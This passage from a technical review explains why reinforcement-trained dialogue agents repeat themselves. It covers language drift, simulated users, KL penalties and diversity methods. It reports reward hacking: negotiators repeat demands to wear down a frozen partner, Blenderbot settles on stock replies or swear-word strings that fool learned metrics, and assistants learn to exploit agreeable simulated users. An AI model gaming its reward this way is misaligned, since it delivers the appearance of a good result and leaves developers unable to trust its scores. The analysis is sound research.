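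Human judgements of the answers support this explanation. Judges agreed with 80 percent of the answers when the question generator and the Oracle learned together, but with only 59 to 68 percent in the judged versions where the Guesser also learned. A Guesser that adapts can learn to interpret answers that are wrong in ordinary English. Zhu and colleagues also found that answers matched human judgement better when the question generator learned alongside the Oracle and the Guesser than when it stayed fixed. They think the question generator shifted towards questions that were easy for the Oracle, the adaptation Strub and colleagues had proposed.

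To limit the drift, Zhu and colleagues deleted questions that contained repeated phrases or nearly duplicated earlier questions before passing the dialogue to the Guesser. An agent that produced mostly such questions would leave the Guesser with too little information and lose its reward. The deletions made the language more understandable and lowered success by only 1.6 points, so the repetition had contributed very little to winning. It probably persisted because the reward did not penalize it. Their question generator also received only the last two rounds of dialogue during reward training, which would make older questions easy to repeat.

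Drift can go much further when training doesn't start from human language. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) used REINFORCE to train two agents to communicate from scratch. One agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style. Each attribute has four possible values, so there are 64 possible objects. The other agent asks two questions and then has to report two of the attributes, such as colour and shape. Each question and each answer is a single symbol with no meaning at the start.

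The agents reached nearly perfect rewards in training under every condition, but their codes differed:

- With 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and named the whole object with a pair of symbols. The pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both meant a filled red triangle. On combinations of attributes that hadn't occurred in training, the agents succeeded only 25.6 percent of the time.
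- With 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, the questioner announced its whole task in the first question, and its second question carried no consistent meaning. The answers made sense only as a pair.
- With 4 symbols for answers and an answerer whose memory Kottur and colleagues erased after every turn, each symbol acquired a fixed meaning. One question symbol asked for the shape and another for the colour, and the answer "1" to the colour question always meant blue.

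The questioner therefore asked more meaningful questions when its partner was more restricted, the opposite of what the adaptation theory suggests for GuessWhat?!. The kind of restriction seems to matter. An answerer without memory forces the questioner to ask for each attribute separately. The GuessWhat?! Oracle also has no memory, but it can't judge colour either, which makes asking about colour pointless.

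### A negotiator that wears its partner down

In negotiation, a weak partner can reward repetition. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to play the negotiation game about books, hats and balls that Abbasnejad and colleagues later used. Each side can earn at most 10 points, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal. The agents first imitated 5,808 human negotiations. One agent then learned by REINFORCE against a frozen copy of the supervised model, because updating both sides made them diverge from human language. The learning agent received one update from human dialogues after every four updates from reward.

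Some versions also planned ahead by generating ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of the negotiation for each, and sending the message with the highest expected score. The table gives each agent's own average score, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent | Score against the supervised model | Deals reached (%) | Score against people | Deals reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
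| Supervised | 5.4 | 87.9 | 4.7 | 76.5 |
| REINFORCE | 7.1 | 89.9 | 4.3 | 67.3 |
| Supervised, planning ahead | 7.3 | 92.9 | 5.2 | 72.1 |
| REINFORCE, planning ahead | 8.3 | 94.4 | 4.6 | 57.2 |

Reward training raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against its training partner, a supervised model, and lowered it by 0.4 against people. Lewis and colleagues observed that agents trained or guided by reward tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The supervised model usually gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Repeating a demand was therefore a good strategy in training but a poor one with the people the agent was meant to negotiate with. Unlike a repeated question to the Oracle in GuessWhat?!, which changes nothing, a repeated demand in a negotiation can change what the other side does.

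Gains made with an artificial partner can also disappear with a human one, even without any such tactic. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (2017), people questioned the answerer in the image-guessing game GuessWhich. The answerer trained by reward had done better than the supervised one in earlier tests between two programs, but people did not do noticeably better with it.

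### Simulated users that can follow a complex question

Developers now often have a language model play the user during training. A language model can understand far more than the GuessWhat?! Oracle, so if the adaptation theory is right, agents trained with one should ask richer questions.

An experiment by M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, fits that prediction. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. An eight-billion-parameter assistant could ask a simulated user one question for each hidden detail. The user knew the full description but was told to answer only what the assistant asked. At the end, the assistant wrote its own description, and the reward was the share of hidden details it contained. The update resembled GRPO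 and gave equal credit to every word the assistant had produced in the conversation.

Training raised the share of recovered details from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. When the assistant wasn't allowed to ask anything, the share was about 14 percent both before and after training, so the improvement came from the questions. These became 22 to 37 words longer in the simulated tests, and according to automated summaries of the human study, fewer were yes-or-no questions. A single reward for the whole conversation evidently doesn't always shorten an agent's questions.

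The trained assistant kept this habit with human partners. In 456 sessions, 76 participants tried to recreate a photograph they could see. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer than the original model's. With the trained assistant, participants answered 2.8 questions per session instead of 4.9, finished sooner, and got images closer to the photograph.

This doesn't isolate the partner's role, because the assistant started as a capable language model and M R and colleagues didn't train a second one against a user who understood only simple questions. The limit on the number of questions also encourages an assistant to ask more in each one, and longer questions aren't necessarily more varied. Still, the change was in the opposite direction from GuessWhat?!, where reward training was associated with shorter questions.

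A simulated user can understand complex questions and still be unrealistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 49.0 percent of the messages from one language model playing a customer were polite, compared with 15.3 percent from real people. Simulated customers also tended to give their full name, email address and order number all at once, which leaves an agent little to ask about. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that some simulated users agree with an assistant's mistakes, and that training can teach the assistant to exploit this. When *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) replaced such users with a model trained on real users' messages, assistants performed worse.

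In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same three-billion-parameter assistant by GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model further trained on the human side of real conversations with chatbots. Two other language models scored each conversation, and the table gives their scores out of 100.

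| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the user model based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Based on real messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Based on other real messages, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing user but are about ten points apart with the more realistic users. In a related comparison, the gap widened as conversations went on.

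In a study with 283 people on writing tasks, the assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6 percent of comparisons with the untrained one, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the realistic user won 58.1 percent. One participant who preferred it described the other as "more generic and repetitive", but that is a single comment, and Suh and colleagues didn't count repetitions.

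Using a larger role-playing model didn't significantly improve the assistant, while using a larger model trained on real messages did. Instructing the role-playing model to adopt different personalities, such as an impatient user, helped, but the assistant still did worse than one trained with the model that had learned from real messages. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) likewise found that simulators trained on logs of real users produced better assistants than role-playing ones.

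## Learned rewards that score a stock reply highest

An open conversation has no winner, so developers who train a chatbot by reward often use a reward model, a network trained to score replies. This adds a possible cause of dull conversation that GuessWhat?! doesn't have. The reward model may give its highest scores to a stock reply, so an agent can settle on that reply because it earns the most reward.

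### Blenderbot and six automatic scores

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) searched for such replies. Researchers had built automatic metrics to replace slow human evaluation of chatbots. Each metric scores a candidate reply to a conversation. Deriu and colleagues used six of these metrics as rewards: ATT, MAUDE, a score from the language model behind the chatbot Blenderbot (BLM), and three versions of USR, one of which combines the other two.

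The agent was Blenderbot itself. It learned by advantage actor-critic, a policy-gradient method in which a second network estimates the expected reward. The conversations came from three collections: DailyDialog, Empathetic Dialogues and PersonaChat. For each of the 18 combinations of score and collection, the researchers ran the training ten times, with 7,500 updates per run, and examined the run with the highest reward. They found three strategies:

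- In 13 combinations, the agent settled on a fixed reply. With BLM on PersonaChat, this reply ended with "what do you like to do in your spare time?" With ATT, it was a string of exclamation marks and swear words.
- In three combinations, the agent copied parts of the conversation, sometimes changing "you" to "I".
- In two combinations, it filled a template. One began "i'm not sure if i'd like to" and continued with words from the conversation.

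With MAUDE on DailyDialog, the fixed reply was "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" In one test conversation, someone asks Mr Zhang whether his superior has given an answer, and he says they had a meeting about it yesterday. MAUDE scored the fixed reply 0.99 out of 1 in that conversation.

"Fixed" is a loose description in some cases. The most common reply made up at least 70 percent of the agent's output in eight of the 13 combinations, but in another, where the most common reply was about spare time, it made up only about 1 percent.

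The table compares the strategies with human replies and with plain copying of the conversation, on two of the collections.

| | DailyDialog: human | Agent's strategy | Copying | PersonaChat: human | Agent's strategy | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, retrieval version | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.925 |
| USR, masked-word version | 0.409 | 0.505 | 0.811 | 0.267 | 0.852 | 0.794 |
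| USR, combined | 7.904 | 7.091 | 9.429 | 7.512 | 7.542 | 8.933 |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.435 | 0.0002 | 0.0024 | 0.813 | 0.0001 |
| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.985 | 0.921 | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.898 |
| BLM | 0.183 | 0.239 | 0.233 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.223 |

Across all three collections, the reply or template that the researchers extracted from each run outscored human replies in 15 of 18 combinations. The trained agents' own output had a higher average score than human replies in 17.

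The human scores on DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues may contain a copying error, because they are identical to another chatbot's scores on five of the six metrics. The PersonaChat scores don't have this problem, and the result there is much the same.

### Was exploration to blame?

Deriu and colleagues suggest that poor exploration may lead the agent to these strategies. In the run they plot, the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92 while the share of the most common reply rose from 0 to 94 percent. The language-model loss, which is low when an agent assigns high probability to its words, fell from about 4 to about 0.5. It rose temporarily midway through, which the researchers interpret as a search for a new strategy.

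The curves show that the agent stopped exploring, but not that more exploration would have produced better conversation. With MAUDE on DailyDialog, the stock reply scores 0.985 and human replies average 0.898. An agent that tried typical human replies would therefore earn less reward, and training would steer it back to the question about the car. Some sensible replies may score as high as the stock one, since 0.898 is an average, but the maximum score is 1, so no reply could beat the stock one by more than 0.015.

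In some combinations, the agent did not reach the highest available reward. With the masked-word version of USR on DailyDialog, it settled on a vague sentence that scored 0.505, although copying the conversation would have scored 0.811. Its strategy was suboptimal in the same sense as that of the GuessWhat?! agents. Better exploration could have found the higher-scoring strategy, but the chatbot would then have repeated what the other person had just said.

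A developer can check for the two faults separately. If good replies written by people score lower than the agent's stock reply, the reward is at fault. If the agent could produce any reply that scores higher than the stock reply, training has not found the highest-scoring reply. This example has both faults.

A reward model that agrees with human ratings on ordinary replies can still give high scores to poor ones. The retrieval version of USR had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.61 with human ratings of replies from people and several chatbots, yet it gave nearly perfect scores to copying and to a stock reply about loving music. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain why this can happen. A reward model learns from a limited set of texts, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. As training changes the policy,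 its replies become less like those the reward model learned from, and the scores become less reliable.

### What a KL penalty preserves

One remedy is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy $\pi$ close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a reward for text that the reference model considers probable. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible policy:

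$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this kind of training as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

The constant disappears when one compares two replies:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

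If the reference model is nine times as likely to ask about spare time as to ask a specific question about the user's new job, and both questions earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the preference stays at 9 to 1 for any $\beta$. The penalty prevents further loss of variety but doesn't restore any. In GuessWhat?!, the supervised model already repeated a question in most games, so staying close to it would also preserve the repetition.

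If the rewards differ by 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the odds change by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. If the stock question has the higher reward, the odds in its favor rise from 9 to 1 to about 491 to 1. If the specific question has the higher reward, it becomes more likely than the stock question, by about 6 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same difference changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and the stock question remains more likely in both cases. With this reward difference, the two questions are equally likely when the specific one has the higher reward and $\beta$ is about 0.091.

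### A chatbot with and without the penalty

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tested the penalty on open conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They used Q-learning, so the experiment didn't test policy-gradient updates. The agent learned from 14,232 stored pairs of user messages and chatbot replies and couldn't try out new replies during training.

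The reward was a hand-designed formula that favoured cheerful user messages, long conversations, laughter, similarity between the user's message and the reply, and questions from the agent. The agent could earn the reward for questions without the user's cooperation.

Without the penalty, the agent asked a question every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed. In a printed conversation, it answered "hey, what's up?" with a reply that began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting", and gave the same reply two turns later. With the penalty, it wrote mostly plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

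People who chatted with the agents rated them on seven-point scales. The table compares the basic agent with the closest version that had the penalty.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.87 | 2.38 |
| Fluency | 2.36 | 3.24 |
| Diversity | 2.20 | 3.42 |
| Relatedness | 1.91 | 2.38 |
| Empathy | 2.58 | 2.56 |

Single ratings have large margins of error, 0.3 to 0.5 points, but the agents with the penalty had significantly higher total ratings as a group. In a separate test, Jaques and colleagues kept the penalty and trained each agent on only one part of the reward. The agent rewarded only for asking questions ranked second of eight in total rating, so the penalty had made an easily exploited reward fairly harmless.

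The penalty limited the damage from a poor reward, but agents with the penalty got no better quality ratings than the model they started from. The diversity ratings can mislead. Another agent without the penalty scored 3.13 on diversity because its replies were close to random, and it had the lowest quality rating of all.

### Weak penalties and small differences

Developers of language models often use much weaker penalties than those in the examples above. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give 0.001 as a common value of $\beta$. At that setting, a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring reply by more than $10^{43}$. The best possible policy then gives practically all its probability to the highest-scoring reply, so collapse is the correct solution to the training problem.

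*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes instead that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every reply the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. Both results follow from the same formula. But a reply with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice, so the guarantee helps little when the penalty is weak.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both numbers equally. They ran ordinary training repeatedly at several penalty strengths, and all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the model had preferred from the start.

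Under the formula, equal rewards should preserve the initial odds between replies, so it doesn't fully explain a complete collapse unless those odds were already extreme. The sampling noise described earlier is a plausible additional cause, since Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal update without such noise leaves the odds between equally rewarded replies unchanged.

In open conversation, equally good replies rarely get equal rewards. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests and compared them with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched the ratings less closely among replies that people rated about equally good. Some of this drop is inevitable, since any correlation tends to weaken when the scores being compared vary less. But if a reward model mistakenly gives one of two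 equally good replies an extra 0.2, training with $\beta = 0.05$ can turn that error into a 55-fold preference.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Reward models usually learn from human ratings, which may themselves favour stock replies. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared 6,874 pairs of human-rated replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more predictable reply more helpful. The paper measured predictability as a reply's average log-probability per token under a language model without chat training. The estimated weight of predictability was 0.57 with one such model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

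Zhang and colleagues describe the reward as true quality plus a bonus for familiar text:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Putting this into the solution for the KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally good replies, training then has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/\gamma$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, $\gamma$ is 2, and a 9 to 1 preference for one reply over another becomes 81 to 1. More data would not help, because even a reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would reproduce the bias, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out.

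The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 don't show how large the effect is in a real model. They apply to log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, and the ratings are on a different scale from a reward model's scores. Predictable text may also be easier to read, so part of the preference may be for real quality.

Measurements at successive stages of training suggest that the ratings explain only part of the loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 continue poems and measured how much its continuations differed in meaning. The diversity score was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after supervised training and 10.8 percent after training on human preferences, so more than two thirds of the loss came before any preference training. The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns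 from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model or policy-gradient updates. Variety can evidently fall during training on preference data even without policy gradient.

Supervised training doesn't always reduce variety, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can end up either less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and the dataset. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues report that the markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's also make replies more alike, even at high temperatures.

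The trained models can still produce some of the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues asked them for five replies with a probability for each, which they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one reply at a time. With this method, Tulu 3's diversity stayed at around 30 percent after each stage of training. However, the stated probabilities may not be the reason for the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all possible answers. In as many as 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers when asked for all of them and 87.2 percent with verbalized sampling.

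### Similar answers from different models

If many developers train on similar data and preferences, their models might also converge on the same replies. Jiang and colleagues had 25 language models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where identical replies score 1. In 79 percent of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the model's own replies was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models independently produced the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

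By comparison, replies to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, since any two replies to the same request share a topic and a format. When they instead compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of the pairs also exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

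The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters of replies, in which time is a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5 percent of 750 replies from 15 newer models and a weaver in only 13.6 percent, along with many rarer images. That is still a strong preference for one idea. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither group has a reliable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

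These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reward training because all the models had already finished training. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity comes from the original training text, preference training or models learning from one another's output.

### Rewarding variety

Developers can also change the reward so that it favors varied replies. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several approaches, including DivPO, which picks good but rare replies as training examples, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

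GX-Chen and colleagues' method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), only changes the rewards of replies that score above a threshold. Among these, it takes the reply $z$ that the reference model finds most probable and gives every other good reply $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

MARA's added reward cancels the reference model's preference between equally good replies. If a stock reply is nine times as probable as an equally good alternative and $\beta$ is 0.05, the alternative gets an extra 0.11 in reward, and the best possible policy uses both equally often. In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced the two numbers at nearly equal rates.

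The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with MARA and compared the method with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other sampled replies as its baseline. They tested MARA with the usual KL penalty and with a "forward" KL penalty, which swaps the two models in the formula.

| | Reward in training | Score from another reward model | Distinct kinds of reply | Diversity of meaning |
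|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.94 | 1.166 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.451 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.604 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Training reward was only slightly lower, and a second reward model scored MARA's replies higher. The forward version produced more distinct kinds of reply than RLOO, although the difference is only about twice its standard error. Diversity of meaning stayed below its original level in every case. Both measures of quality come from reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would find the replies better or worse.

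*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising the average reward itself. A KL penalty counteracts the collapse but doesn't remove this cause. The paper instead divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. If two equally good replies have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a reward of 1 becomes about 1.1 for the common reply and 10 for the rare one. Training then leads to a policy that uses each reply in proportion to its reward.

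Such a policy also keeps using mediocre replies. If one reply has a reward of 1 and another has a reward of 0.5, it would choose the worse one a third of the time and get an average reward of 0.83, whereas always choosing the better one would get 1. The shortfall could be much larger in open conversation, where a model can produce far more mediocre replies than good ones.

Huang and colleagues try to avoid this drawback with a conditional KL penalty, which limits changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers but leaves the model freer to abandon wrong ones. They report that it preserves variety and restricts gains in reward less than the ordinary penalty does. The method needs a way to tell correct answers from wrong ones, so it can be applied to mathematics problems but not to a chat about someone's spare time.
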